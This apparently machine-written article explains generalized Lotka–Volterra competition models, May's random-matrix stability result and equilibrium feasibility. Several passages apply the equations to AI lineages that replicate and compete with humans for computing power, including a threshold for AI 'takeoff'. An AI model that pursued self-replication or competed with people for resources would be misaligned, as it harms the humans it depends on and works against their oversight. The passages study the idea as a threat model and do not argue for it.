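# Generalized multispecies Lotka–Volterra models and the stability of crowded communities

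## From one competitor to many: the equations

Generalized Lotka–Volterra equations describe how the sizes of several populations change over time when each population helps or harms the growth of the others. Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, and Vito Volterra, an Italian mathematician, independently developed the original two-species version in the 1920s. According to Stefano Allesina's lecture notes *Generalized Lotka-Volterra*, Volterra took up the subject because his son-in-law had noticed that predatory fish in the Adriatic multiplied while the First World War stopped fishing there. Ecologists have since extended the equations to any number of species and use them to work out which mixtures of species can last. They need the extended version to determine, for example, whether a population that could survive alongside any single rival can also survive alongside many at once.

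Some researchers now ask this about people and artificial intelligence. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, point out that families of AI models replicate through deployment, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Natural selection can then operate even if no AI system intends to reproduce. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) contains a note asking AI models not to make themselves evolve, on the ground that evolving replicators become a species of their own and species compete for resources. The note adds that competition for chips and energy has arguably begun. Mathematical models of the relationship between people and AI often treat AI as a single party, as do most of the results in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), but AI model families also compete with one another. Many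 families might burden people more than one would, or they might limit each other's growth and leave people more room. The equations show which quantities determine which effect is larger.

### One population, then two

The starting point is a population on its own. Pierre Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838, and Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed found it again in 1920:

dN/dt = r N (1 − N/K)

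N is the population's abundance, or size, and dN/dt is its rate of change. The growth rate r is what each individual would add per unit of time if nothing held the population back. K is the carrying capacity, the abundance that the population reaches when it lives alone. In the 1930s the biologist Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence*, described the term in brackets as the share of "still vacant places". He put five *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled animal, into half a cubic centimetre of food medium and counted them daily for six days. Growth levelled off around the fourth day at K = 375, and the fitted r was 2.309 per day. Each animal therefore adds about 2.3 a day when there are five in the tube and almost every place is vacant, but only about 0.46 when there are 300 and a fifth of the places remain.

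A competitor takes up some of the vacant places as well. For two populations the equations become:

dN_1/dt = r_1 N_1 (1 − (N_1 + a_12 N_2)/K_1)

dN_2/dt = r_2 N_2 (1 − (N_2 + a_21 N_1)/K_2)

The competition coefficient a_12 measures how much one unit of population 2 reduces population 1's per-capita growth, relative to one unit of population 1 itself. If a_12 is 0.5, two units of population 2 reduce that growth as much as one more unit of population 1 would.

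To find out whether both can last, suppose that population 2 lives alone at K_2 and a few individuals of population 1 arrive. They increase only if a_12 K_2 is smaller than K_1. By the same reasoning, population 2 can enter a world full of population 1 only if a_21 K_1 is smaller than K_2. The two coexist stably when each can invade the other, which Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024), in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, derive as the central result for two species. In the present notation the condition is:

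a_12 < K_1/K_2 < 1/a_21

If K_1 = 100, K_2 = 80 and both coefficients are 0.5, the ratio of carrying capacities is 1.25. This lies between 0.5 and 2, so the populations coexist, with population 1 at 80 and population 2 at 40. If a_21 rises to 0.9, the upper limit falls to 1.11 and population 2 dies out, because population 1 at its carrying capacity limits population 2 as much as 90 of its own members would, which exceeds its carrying capacity of 80. If a_12 also rises, to 1.5, neither population can invade when the other is established, so the one with the initial advantage excludes the other.

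The growth rates r_1 and r_2 do not appear in the condition. With two populations, they affect how quickly the system reaches its outcome but not whether coexistence is possible. Even equal carrying capacities do not guarantee coexistence. If K_1 equals K_2 and both coefficients are above 1, the condition fails because each population limits the other more than it limits itself.

### The general form

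For a community of S populations, the equation for population i is:

dN_i/dt = r_i N_i (1 − Σ_j a_ij N_j / K_i)

Σ_j is the sum over all populations j from 1 to S, including i itself, for which a_ii = 1. N_i, r_i and K_i are the abundance, growth rate and carrying capacity of population i. The coefficient a_ij converts the abundance of population j into the abundance of population i that would have the same competitive effect on i. *Integrating metabolic scaling and coexistence theories* uses the same form, measuring each population by its mass per unit of area and giving a_ij in units of mass of i per mass of j. When we study how one population fares among its rivals, we call it the focal population, and the rivals' part of the sum is the competitive load on it.

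The equations also allow negative coefficients. A negative a_ij means that population j raises the effective carrying capacity of population i. The signs of a_ij and a_ji together determine the type of relationship between the two populations. In the table, K_1 = 100 and K_2 = 80 throughout, and only the signs change.

| Relationship | a_12 | a_21 | Abundances at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
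| Competition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 and 40 |
| Population 2 preys on population 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 48 and 104 |
| Mutualism (each helps the other) | −0.5 | −0.5 | about 187 and 173 |

The predator in the table can reach 80 without its prey, so it must have other food. For a predator that starves on its own, ecologists use a more general form of the equation, dN_i/dt = N_i (r_i + Σ_j A_ij N_j), in which r_i can be negative and no carrying capacity appears. In both versions, if two mutualists benefit each other strongly enough, each population's growth feeds the other's and both go to infinity. In the version with carrying capacities, this happens when the product of the two coefficients exceeds 1. The equations therefore suit competition and predation better than strong mutualism.

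### Three populations and the vocabulary of coexistence

The competition matrix is the S × S table of all competition coefficients. Row i lists everything that holds back population i. The following matrix comes from Allesina's notes, with every carrying capacity set at 100:

| | from population 1 | from population 2 | from population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on population 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| on population 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
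| on population 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |

Every pair in this community can coexist, because the carrying capacities are equal and every coefficient between different populations is below 1. Populations 1 and 2 would settle at about 53 each, as would populations 2 and 3. Populations 1 and 3 would settle at about 67 each.

The three populations cannot all coexist. At an equilibrium, no population grows or shrinks. To find one with all three present, we set each growth rate to zero and solve the three linear equations, which gives abundances of −83, 250 and −83. An equilibrium is feasible if every abundance is positive, so this one is not feasible. A second set of Allesina's notes, *Generalized Lotka-Volterra model*, proves that without a feasible equilibrium at least one population must die out or grow without limit. These three compete and limit themselves, so none can grow without limit, and at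 least one must die out.

The invasion growth rate shows which. It is the per-head growth rate of a population while it is rare and the others are at their usual abundances. For population 2, facing populations 1 and 3 at 67 each, it is r_2 (1 − (0.9 × 66.7 + 0.9 × 66.7)/100), or −0.2 r_2, so population 2 shrinks whenever it is rare. A single rival at its carrying capacity of 100 slows population 2's growth as much as 90 of its own members would. That is below population 2's carrying capacity of 100, so it can still grow. Two rivals reduce each other to 67, but together they have the effect of 120 members, which is above that capacity. So the answer to the opening question can be no, even when the rivals weaken one another.

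If competition is weaker, with each 0.9 in the matrix replaced by 0.6, the equilibrium is about 51, 38 and 51, which is feasible. A feasible equilibrium may still be unstable. An equilibrium is stable if the community returns to it after a small disturbance, and mathematicians test this with eigenvalues. Any small disturbance is a combination of basic patterns, as many as there are populations, and the eigenvalues are the rates at which these patterns grow or fade. A pattern fades if its eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive, so a single positive eigenvalue makes the equilibrium unstable.

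With all growth rates equal to 1, the eigenvalues in the weaker version are −1, −0.26 and −0.15. All three are negative, so the equilibrium is stable. A disturbance that raises or lowers every population by the same proportion fades fastest. The slowest to fade is a surplus of two units in population 2 with a shortage of one unit each in populations 1 and 3, which takes about four and a half units of time to halve.

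Feasible equilibria can also be unstable. If every coefficient between different populations is 1.5, three populations can balance at 25 each, but one eigenvalue is +0.125. A small advantage then grows by about an eighth per unit of time until one population has displaced the other two. Which one wins depends on the head start, as in the corresponding two-population case.

Species can persist even when their equilibrium is unstable. Eigenvalues can come in pairs that describe oscillation, and with three or more competitors, populations can cycle for ever around an equilibrium they never reach. In one such case in Allesina's notes, the abundances average 0.057, 0.015 and 0.028 over time, almost exactly the equilibrium values. Lasting coexistence among competitors therefore requires a feasible equilibrium but not a stable one. With four competitors, the motion can be chaotic. *Stochastic individual-bases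 models* (2026), a mathematical book on population models, credits Zeeman with a complete analysis of three competing species and says the same analysis for four or more seems out of reach.

For this reason, work on large communities relies on statistics. In 1972 Robert May drew the effects of species on one another at random and found that the equilibrium is stable if S C σ² is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1 (summarised in Akjouj, Barbier and colleagues, *Complex Systems in Ecology*, 2022). Here C is the share of pairs that interact and σ is the typical size of the random effects. Akjouj and colleagues call an equilibrium uninvadable if every absent species has an invasion growth rate of zero or less, and any stable equilibrium must be uninvadable.

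### What the symbols would mean for AI

To apply the equations to AI, Lo and Zhao count instances, each a fixed amount of computing power that is enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger deployed model counts as several instances, so the abundance of AI measures computing power, not the number of models or products. An AI lineage consists of the instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of one model family or training recipe. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

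*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* uses a different definition, counting all AI systems in use at a given time, including copies and variants. That works for modeling a bargain between two parties, but it doesn't show the competition among lineages that matters here.

With Lo and Zhao's units, N_h would be the number of people and N_j the number of instances in lineage j. K_h would be the number of people that land, energy and the economy could support without AI. The coefficient a_hj would be the number of people whose room one instance of lineage j takes up. The choice of reference model is arbitrary but doesn't affect the load a_hj N_j, because a reference model twice as large halves N_j and doubles a_hj.

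K_j is harder to define, because an AI lineage living alone would have nobody to supply its power or repair its hardware. If a lineage depends on people completely, its K_j in the strict sense is zero. A modeller would have to define K_j instead as the abundance the lineage reaches with people present and no rival lineages, or switch to the more general equation with a negative growth rate and a benefit from humans.

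The sign of a_hj is also uncertain. In Lo and Zhao's model, activity that serves people raises human growth and activity devoted to self-replication lowers it, so a lineage's coefficient could be positive or negative, and could change with the lineage's behaviour.

An instance is defined as a fixed amount of computing power. If two AI lineages competed only for computing power, one instance of either would therefore displace exactly one of the other, and both competition coefficients would equal 1. The coexistence condition would then fail for any pair of carrying capacities, and the lineage with the larger capacity would displace the other. For several lineages to coexist in this model, each must limit itself more than it limits the others, perhaps because they serve different customers.

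Akjouj and colleagues note that the main reliable way to measure such coefficients in ecology is to observe each species alone and in combination, which is possible only in small experiments. Nobody can observe people and AI lineages this way, so any value for a_hj is at present an assumption.

### What the equations leave out

The equations use constant coefficients, but in real communities the coefficients often vary. Cui and colleagues compare the equations to the theory of elasticity, which describes how a material responds to a small push near its resting state. They derive each coefficient as a rate of change at one particular equilibrium, and its value generally differs when a different set of species is present. In their example, microbes live on nutrients that flow in from outside. How strongly two microbes compete depends on how much of each nutrient is left, which depends on every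 other consumer in the tank. A coefficient measured between two populations may therefore be wrong once a third arrives, a serious weakness for predicting how a population that can handle one rival would do against many.

The same example also violates the assumption that effects add up. Each species' equation sums the separate effects of all its rivals at their current abundances. The equations have no term for what ecologists call higher-order interactions, in which one species changes the effect that another has on a third.

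The equations also leave out space, so the effect of one individual on another does not depend on where they are. A fuller model, which Cui and colleagues also write down, divides the world into patches linked by migration, so a species that is outcompeted in one patch can persist in another and return.

The equations also leave out chance. Akjouj and colleagues show how they arise from individual births and deaths when populations are very large, because random fluctuations then average out. In the equations, a declining population approaches zero but never reaches it, whereas a real population of a few dozen can die out by chance.

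In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a population that limits itself always has its fastest per-head growth when it is rare. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) builds a model in which this need not hold. In that model, the chance that a joint attempt to add new AI units succeeds depends on how many units collaborate, which creates a threshold population for takeoff. Such a lineage could fail to establish itself when small but spread rapidly once large, so its invasion growth rate would be a poor guide to the danger it poses.

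Finally, the equations leave out evolution. This may be acceptable for slow-breeding animals over the time a community takes to settle. It is a much less safe assumption for AI, because by Lo and Zhao's count dozens of AI generations pass within one human generation, and developers can deliberately alter a lineage's behaviour at each of them. The coefficients could change long before the human population came near equilibrium.

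## May's result that random complexity destabilizes a community

May's 1972 result contradicted what most ecologists then believed. Dunne, in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, traces the view that "complexity begets stability" back at least to 1880. Its best-known argument came from the ecologist Robert MacArthur, who observed in 1955 that a food web is more stable if energy can pass through it along more alternative pathways (Thorne, 2026, *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*). A predator with five kinds of prey, for example, can eat the other four if one becomes scarce. Field observations seemed to support this view. Species-rich rainforests tend to be stable over time, while sparser arctic communities often go through large fluctuations, extinctions and invasions (Mazzarisi and Smerlak, 2024, *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*).

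In 1970 Gardner and Ashby used a computer to test how often randomly connected systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables were stable. As they raised the connectance, the share of possible links that exist, the systems were usually stable up to a critical level and then suddenly became unstable. But a forest has far more than ten species, and the trials could not show how the critical level changes as a system grows. May worked this out for large systems.

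### May's argument

May started with a community at rest at an equilibrium and did not specify the equations that had brought it there. Let x_i be the distance of population i from its equilibrium abundance. If all these distances are small, the equations become approximately linear, whatever their original form:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j M_ij x_j

Each entry M_ij of the community matrix is the effect that one extra unit of species j has on the growth of species i near the equilibrium. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, M_ij equals −r_i N_i a_ij / K_i, where r_i is the intrinsic growth rate of species i, N_i its equilibrium abundance, K_i its carrying capacity, and a_ij the competition coefficient.

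May then assumed that each species would return to its equilibrium after a disturbance if nothing else changed. He used this return time as the unit of time, which makes every M_ii equal to −1. Without interactions between species, every disturbance would fade at this rate.

May drew the remaining entries at random. Each is zero with probability 1 − C and otherwise comes from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so that helpful and harmful effects are equally likely. Randomness enters only when the matrix is drawn. After that the community follows fixed rules, and one can ask how likely a community drawn this way is to be stable.

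The community's stability depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix. Each eigenvalue corresponds to a pattern of disturbance, and in a large random matrix many of these patterns oscillate as they grow or fade. The real part of the eigenvalue is the pattern's growth rate, and the imaginary part is its speed of oscillation. We can plot each eigenvalue as a point, with the growth rate on the horizontal axis. In its simplest form, the main result is that if the entries of a large S × S matrix are independent and have mean zero and variance 1/S, the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disk of radius 1 (Baron 2026, *Random matrix theory*).

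May's entries have variance Cσ², because only a share C of them differ from zero. This is SC σ² times the variance in Baron's example, and the radius grows by the square root of that factor, to σ√(SC). The self-damping of −1 moves the whole circle one unit to the left. Its rightmost point, the growth rate of the most dangerous pattern, is then −1 + σ√(SC). The equilibrium is stable if this is negative:

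σ√(SC) < 1

The product SC is the average number of species that directly affect a given species. The square root appears because positive and negative effects partly cancel, so quadrupling this number only about doubles the combined effect.

With 100 species and a connectance of 0.1, each species is affected by about ten others, and σ must be below 1/√10, or about 0.32, for the community to be stable. With 1,000 species and the same connectance, each is affected by about a hundred others, and σ must be below 0.10. A typical effect between species can therefore be at most about a third as strong as a species' own damping in the smaller community, and a tenth as strong in the larger one.

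The switch from almost certain stability to almost certain instability is very sharp in a large community but more gradual in a small one, where a few random draws can decide the outcome. May nevertheless found that his formula differed from the results of Gardner and Ashby's trials by no more than 30%, even with four variables.

May's result allows large communities to be stable, but only if they have something that a random draw with strong effects would not provide. Akjouj and colleagues think that May read it this way, since he wrote that nature must use "devious strategies" to keep diverse ecosystems in a stable equilibrium.

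### Weak links and separate blocks

May drew two corollaries and warned that both were only qualitative. The first is a trade-off between the number of links and their strength. Two communities of the same size have similar stability if σ²C is the same in both, so if species in one interact with four times as many others, their interactions must be half as strong. The ecologist Ramón Margalef had already observed that in nature, species that interact weakly do so with many others, while strong interactions tend to occur in systems with few species.

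The second corollary is that arranging the links in blocks can make a community more likely to be stable. May used Gardner and Ashby's calculations to compare two arrangements in communities of 12 species. When the links were scattered at random and the connectance was 15%, the community was almost never stable. When the same number of links sat inside three separate blocks of four species, each with a connectance of 45%, the community was stable 35% of the time.

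The stability condition alone would not predict this difference. Both arrangements average 1.8 links per species (12 × 0.15 and 4 × 0.45). Gardner and Ashby's effects had a variance of 1/3, so σ√(SC) is about 0.77 in both cases, which exceeds their self-damping of about 0.55. The blocks do better because they are small enough to be stable by chance. All three must be stable for the community to be stable, so the overall rate of 35% implies that each was stable about 70% of the time. With three blocks of 400 species and the same number of links per species, chance would have almost no effect, and the blocks would be as unstable as the undivided community.

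### Predators, mutualists and competitors

In May's model, the effect of species i on species j is independent of the effect of j on i. Among pairs with effects in both directions, about half are therefore predator and prey, a quarter are competitors and a quarter are mutualists. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, calculated what happens with other mixtures. The quantity that matters most is the correlation ρ between the two effects within a pair. If ρ is not zero, the circle of eigenvalues becomes an ellipse whose horizontal half-width is σ√(SC)(1 + ρ), and the condition becomes:

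σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < 1

A predator benefits from its prey and harms it, so the two effects have opposite signs and ρ is negative. If the prey becomes more abundant, the predator does too, which reduces the prey again. Competition instead amplifies an increase, because a surplus of one competitor reduces the other, which lets the first increase further.

With normally distributed effects, Allesina and Tang found that ρ is −2/π, or about −0.64, if every pair is predator and prey. The limit on σ√(SC) then rises from 1 to about 2.75. For a random mixture of competing and mutualistic pairs, ρ is about +0.64 and the limit falls to about 0.61. If σ is 0.5 and the connectance is 0.1, random communities become unstable at about 40 species, predator–prey communities at about 304 and the mixture at about 15. The random and predator–prey matrices contain effects of the same average size, with as many positive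 as negative, and differ only in how the effects are paired.

Allesina and Tang also used simulations to look for the largest community that was stable at least half the time. The table gives their results for a connectance of 0.25, σ = 0.5 and a self-damping of 2, twice May's value.

| Type of interaction | Largest community (species) |
|---|---|
| Predator and prey, paired at random | 745 |
| Predator and prey, cascade food web | 649 |
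| Predator and prey, niche food web | 295 |
| Random, as in May's model | 109 |
| Competition only | 50 |
| Mixture of competition and mutualism | 41 |
| Mutualism only | 18 |

The cascade and niche models are rules for generating realistic food webs. In the cascade model, for example, each species can eat only species ranked below it. Allesina and Tang found that such structure reduced stability, although ecologists had generally expected it to add stability. They caution that the effects between species in their analysis all have the same expected size, whereas in nature a species with many kinds of prey probably affects each of them less. Realistic structure might still add stability if the interaction strengths follow a suitable pattern.

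If a community has many weak effects and a few strong ones, with σ unchanged, the two effects in a pair are less closely matched in size and ρ moves towards zero. Unexpectedly, this makes communities of competitors or mutualists more stable but predator–prey communities less stable. If each predator's gain instead closely matches its prey's loss, ρ approaches −1 and the ellipse becomes very narrow. The published abstract, reproduced in Allesina Lab's *Stability criteria in Nature*, concludes that tightly coupled predator–prey networks can be stable at any size.

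### When every species competes

So far the average effect between species has been zero, except in the last rows of the table. In a community of competitors, every effect is harmful, so the average is negative. Suppose that all abundances are equal and that r_i/K_i is the same for every species. With a suitable unit of time, the community matrix is then the negative of the competition matrix. Let the competition coefficients between different species have mean m and standard deviation σ, and let every species compete with every other (C = 1).

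Gibbs, Grilli and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of population abundances on the stability of large random ecosystems*, give the eigenvalues of such a matrix. One stands apart from the rest, at −1 − (S − 1)m, which is far to the left. The others fill an ellipse with its centre at −1 + m and a horizontal half-width of σ√S(1 + ρ). The rightmost point of the ellipse must be below zero, so the condition is:

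σ√S(1 + ρ) < 1 − m

With 100 species, an average coefficient of 0.5 and no correlation, 10σ must be less than 0.5, so σ must be below 0.05. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them would then have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The species can therefore compete quite strongly as long as the strength of competition is almost uniform. The next table gives the largest permitted σ for other cases without correlation.

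| Average coefficient m | 10 species | 100 species | 1,000 species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

Average competition reduces the margin for stability by the same amount whatever the number of species. Suppose that a community has 100 species, that every coefficient between different species is 0.5, and that a disturbance adds one unit to species 1 and removes one unit from species 2. Species 1's surplus pushes it back at a rate of 1, but the shortage of species 2 reduces that rate by 0.5, so species 1 returns at a rate of 0.5. The other 98 species are unaffected, because the extra competition from species 1 cancels the missing competition from species 2. The rate would be the same with ten species or ten thousand. If instead every species gains one unit, each is pushed back by its own surplus and by 99 enlarged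 competitors, and the return rate is 50.5, which corresponds to the eigenvalue that stands apart from the others.

If competition varies, so that species 1 and species 2 affect species 3 unequally, their changes no longer cancel and the abundance of species 3 changes too. Species 3 then disturbs species 4 to 100, each by a slightly different amount. Each additional species gives these uncancelled effects another route back to species 1, and their combined size grows with √S. A community with uniform competition can therefore gain species without limit as long as m is below 1, but with any fixed amount of variation, adding species eventually destabilizes it.

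The limit is stricter when the effects two species have on each other are positively correlated. Akjouj and colleagues note that competition can produce a symmetric matrix, in which two species affect each other equally. Then ρ is 1, and the limit for 100 species and m = 0.5 falls from 0.05 to 0.025. The limit also falls as m approaches 1. For AI lineages that competed only for computing power, m would equal 1 and the limit would be zero, leaving no room for variation.

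### Testing May's assumptions

May's derivation was not a complete proof. He adapted a method that the physicist Eugene Wigner had developed for symmetric matrices, though he acknowledged that his matrices are not symmetric in general. Cohen and Newman (1984) constructed counterexamples in *The Stability of Large Random Matrices and Their Products* showing that the criteria do not hold as generally as May had proposed. They left open whether the criteria hold under tighter assumptions.

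Mathematicians have since proved a version with explicit conditions. Akjouj and colleagues state it for independent entries drawn from one distribution with mean zero and finite variance. The distribution may be rescaled as S grows but must otherwise stay the same. The objection therefore limits where the result applies but does not refute it. A community whose effects changed in kind as it grew, for instance by relying on fewer and stronger links, would not meet these conditions.

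Critics have also objected that May ignored abundances. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a species' abundance multiplies every effect on that species, including its own damping. Rare species therefore respond more slowly than common ones, and no real community has the uniform damping that May assumed. The omission seemed serious because the way abundance varies among species is one of the most studied patterns in ecology.

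Gibbs and colleagues tested how often unequal abundances destabilize a community. They drew random interaction matrices that were stable when all abundances were equal, and then gave the species random unequal abundances. They made 15,000 such draws for each combination of settings, and the share that became unstable fell exponentially as the number of species rose. The same happened when they drew the growth rates at random and let these determine the abundances. For uncorrelated effects they also derived the result mathematically. Unequal abundances change how quickly a large community recovers but almost never whether it recovers. They also argue that an average level of competition doesn't alter this conclusion, because it shifts the relevant eigenvalues equally. Assuming equal abundances in the competitive condition is therefore harmless in a large community, although it can matter in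 a community of a few species. These results apply only if the equilibrium is feasible, meaning that every species has a positive abundance there.

Thorne, an ecologist at the British Antarctic Survey, objects to the reliance on random matrices. The 2026 paper instead uses a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. The method is to find a quantity that measures the total size of a disturbance and show that it always shrinks. The simplest choice is the sum of the squares of the x_i. Its rate of change depends only on each species' self-damping, d_i, which can differ between species, and on the average of the two effects in each pair, (M_ij + M_ji)/2. If a predator gains exactly as much from its prey as the prey loses, that average is zero. A community with only such pairs is stable at any size and any interaction strength.

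This method applies to one particular community, needs no statistical assumptions, and can show how fast the community recovers. But the simple version gives only a sufficient condition, so a community can fail it and still be stable. Thorne presents the method as a way to find which structures keep large systems stable, and writes that it does not negate May's results. The method is less useful for competitors than for predators and prey, because the effects of two competitors on each other are both negative and cannot cancel.

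### Interactions that change over time

May's matrix is fixed once drawn, whereas real species interact differently from season to season. Cohen and Newman studied a model in which the matrix is redrawn at every time step, and obtained a criterion of the same form as May's. With every species linked to every other, a large community is stable if Sσ² is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. Cohen and Newman (1988) explain in *Dynamic Basis of Food Web Organization* that their model does not allow May's missing links, because if each effect had some chance of being zero at each step, all of them would eventually be zero at once and the disturbance would vanish.

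Ferraro, Grilletta and colleagues (2026), in *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?*, let the effects drift continuously. Each effect fluctuates at random around zero and gradually loses its connection to its earlier values over a correlation time τ, which they measure in units of a species' own return time. The critical value of σ√(SC) is then the smallest positive R that satisfies

J′_2τ(2τR) = 0

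where J′ is the slope of a Bessel function, one of a standard family of oscillating functions. If τ is very long, R is 1, as in May's model. Solving the equation gives about 1.18 for τ = 5, 1.53 for τ = 1 and 1.84 for τ = 0.5. Because the condition contains the square root of S, a community with τ = 1 can have about 2.3 times as many species as May's condition allows.

When species' effects on one another change over time, a community can at any moment have patterns of disturbance that would grow if those effects stayed fixed. But these patterns keep changing, so a disturbance does not stay in any growing pattern long enough to become large.

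The formula does not apply exactly to the Lotka–Volterra equations, so Ferraro and colleagues simulated them. They ran two copies of a community with the same fluctuating coefficients but different starting abundances. The copies converged on the same trajectory under conditions where fixed coefficients would have produced chaos. Stability here means that the starting abundances eventually stop affecting the community, although its abundances never settle. The result depends on the coefficients fluctuating around a constant average, so it does not cover a steady trend, such as a competitor that becomes stronger with each generation.

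### Growth laws that reverse the result

A more fundamental objection is that May's argument treats self-damping as fixed while the number of species changes. Mazzarisi and Smerlak show that this assumption can fail, because adding species also moves the equilibrium and can change the damping there. The form of the original equations can therefore matter, although May's argument appears to apply to any equations because it starts after they have been linearized.

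In their model, a population with abundance x produces new members at a rate proportional to x^α and loses members to competition at a rate proportional to x^β. Both exponents are 1 in the Lotka–Volterra equations. Their condition for that case is σ√S < 1 − m, which matches the competitive condition above when there is no correlation. Adding species destabilizes the community if α is larger than β but stabilizes it if α is smaller, and they call the stabilizing case "anti-May" behaviour.

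A simple example uses their formula for identical competitors with α = 1, β = 1.5, losses also proportional to each rival's abundance, and no further self-limitation. With two species, a small difference in abundance grows at a rate of 0.5. With three, the rate is zero. With four or more, the difference shrinks, at a rate of 0.49 for 101 species. When a species becomes more abundant, its losses rise faster than its production, which restrains it however many rivals it has. The decline of a single rival reduces its losses, but this effect becomes less important as the number of rivals grows.

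In simulations with α = 1 and β = 1.5, communities with more species were more likely to be stable even when the competition coefficients varied randomly, provided that their mean and spread stayed the same. Too much variation still caused instability in communities of any size.

It is not yet clear how often nature meets the condition. Individual organisms grow roughly in proportion to their mass to the power 3/4, and Mazzarisi and Smerlak report that a similar pattern seems to recur in whole ecological communities, for unknown reasons. With α = 3/4 and β = 1, diversity would be stabilizing. They also identify a broad class of models in which diversity remains destabilizing. In these models, the per-capita growth rate of each species can be any decreasing function of a weighted sum of all abundances. The Lotka–Volterra equations belong to this class, so a modeller who chooses them has already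 made diversity destabilizing.

### Instability and extinction

A community will leave an unstable equilibrium, but the eigenvalues do not show where it will go because they describe only small disturbances. If σ√(SC) is 1.1, the fastest-growing disturbance increases at a rate of 0.1 per return time and doubles in about seven return times. Once the disturbance is large, the linear approximation fails, and predicting what follows requires the full equations.

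An unstable community may lose some species, leaving a smaller set that is stable. With 1,000 species, a connectance of 0.1 and σ = 0.2, σ√(SC) is 2, twice May's limit. If extinctions were random, the community would have to shrink to about 250 species to reach the limit. In practice, the species most harmed by the others would tend to die out first, so the survivors could be more compatible than a random sample of the same size.

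Other communities lose their equilibrium but keep their species, as when competitors cycle forever. Cohen and Newman are therefore not surprised that ecologists observe natural communities that fail the test of local stability. Akjouj and colleagues make a similar point about communities that persist in a steady state away from equilibrium, and conclude that May's condition may not limit the number of species at all. Computer simulations of large communities also produce such persistent fluctuations, though a population that repeatedly becomes very small can die out by chance. Field ecologists have found no clear support for May's condition.

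Meeting May's stability condition does not guarantee that every species survives, either. May assumed that an equilibrium existed with every species present, and asked only whether the community would return to it. The three competitors in the earlier example had no such equilibrium, so at least one was bound to disappear. A growing community can lose species in this way before it reaches May's limit.

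## Feasibility: when the equations leave no room for every species

May's argument depends on an equilibrium with every species present, which Akjouj and colleagues list as its first assumption. The Lotka–Volterra equations do not guarantee one, because the carrying capacities and competition coefficients determine the equilibrium abundances, and some of these can be negative.

The objection is almost as old as May's result. *Feasibility and Single Parameter Scaling of Extinctions in Large Ecological Communities* (Jacquod, 2026) traces it to a 1974 paper in which A. Roberts argued that feasibility and stability deserve equal attention. Ecologists have still studied feasibility much less than stability.

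### Solving for the abundances

Setting every growth rate to zero, as in the first section, gives a set of linear equations, Σ_j a_ij N_j = K_i, with the solution

N = A⁻¹K

If the competition matrix A has an inverse A⁻¹, the only possible equilibrium with every species present is N* = A⁻¹K, where K is the list of carrying capacities (Çelik, Haas and colleagues, 2025, *Strata of Ecological Coexistence via Grassmannians*). If any abundance in N* is negative, the species cannot all coexist at equilibrium.

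Take the three competitors from the first section, each with a carrying capacity of 100. Populations 1 and 3 affect each other with a coefficient of 0.5, and population 2 had a coefficient of 0.9 with both. Suppose that this is 0.8 instead. The inverse is then:

| | K_1 | K_2 | K_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N_1 | 3.27 | −3.64 | 1.27 |
| N_2 | −3.64 | 6.82 | −3.64 |
| N_3 | 1.27 | −3.64 | 3.27 |

Each entry is the change in one population's equilibrium abundance when one carrying capacity rises by one unit, including all indirect effects. Multiplying each row by the carrying capacities gives abundances of 91, −45 and 91. Population 2's abundance is negative, although it can coexist with either rival alone.

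The value −45 has no biological meaning, but it arises because population 2's carrying capacity is too low. Without population 2, its rivals settle at 67 each and together limit its growth as much as 107 of its own members would, which is more than its carrying capacity of 100. The inverse of the interaction matrix gives the same threshold. Each unit added to K_2 raises N_2 by 6.82, so K_2 must rise by 6.7, to about 107, before N_2 reaches zero. If K_2 is 110, the equilibrium is 55, 23 and 55, and all three persist.

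A stability test of May's kind would miss the problem. If the three abundances were equal, the community matrix would have eigenvalues of −2.41, −0.50 and −0.09, so every disturbance would fade. But the coefficients that determine these eigenvalues also determine the abundances, which cannot be equal.

### Why coexistence needs a feasible equilibrium

As the first section mentioned, a Lotka–Volterra community without a feasible equilibrium cannot keep all its populations within bounds. The proof in Allesina's notes, *Lecture 3 Generalized Lotka-Volterra model*, relies on averages over time. Dividing each equation by N_i and averaging from time 0 to time T gives

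[log N_i(T) − log N_i(0)] / T = r_i (1 − Σ_j a_ij N̄_j / K_i)

where N̄_j is the average abundance of population j over that period. Suppose that every abundance stays above some fixed positive level and below some fixed maximum. The numerator on the left then stays bounded while T grows, so the left side tends to zero. The averages must therefore satisfy the same linear equations as the equilibrium. Averages of positive numbers are positive, so the equilibrium is feasible. If there is no feasible equilibrium, the supposition is false, and at least one population must come ever closer to zero or grow without limit.

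Song et al. (2018) stress that coexistence requires an equilibrium at which every species has positive abundance, whether or not that equilibrium is stable. Without one, the species cannot coexist through cycles or chaos either.

The theorem does not identify the population that disappears, and the signs of the solution are not always a reliable guide. With the original coefficient of 0.9, the solution was −83, 250 and −83, yet population 2, the only one with a positive value, dies out. The matrix in that case has a negative determinant, and Çelik and colleagues show that an equilibrium can be both feasible and stable only if the determinant is positive.

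Whether a population survives therefore depends partly on coefficients that do not involve it. If populations 1 and 3 affected each other with a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would settle at 56 each without population 2. Their combined effect on population 2 would be equivalent to 89 of its own members, and it would survive even though its own coefficients and carrying capacity had not changed.

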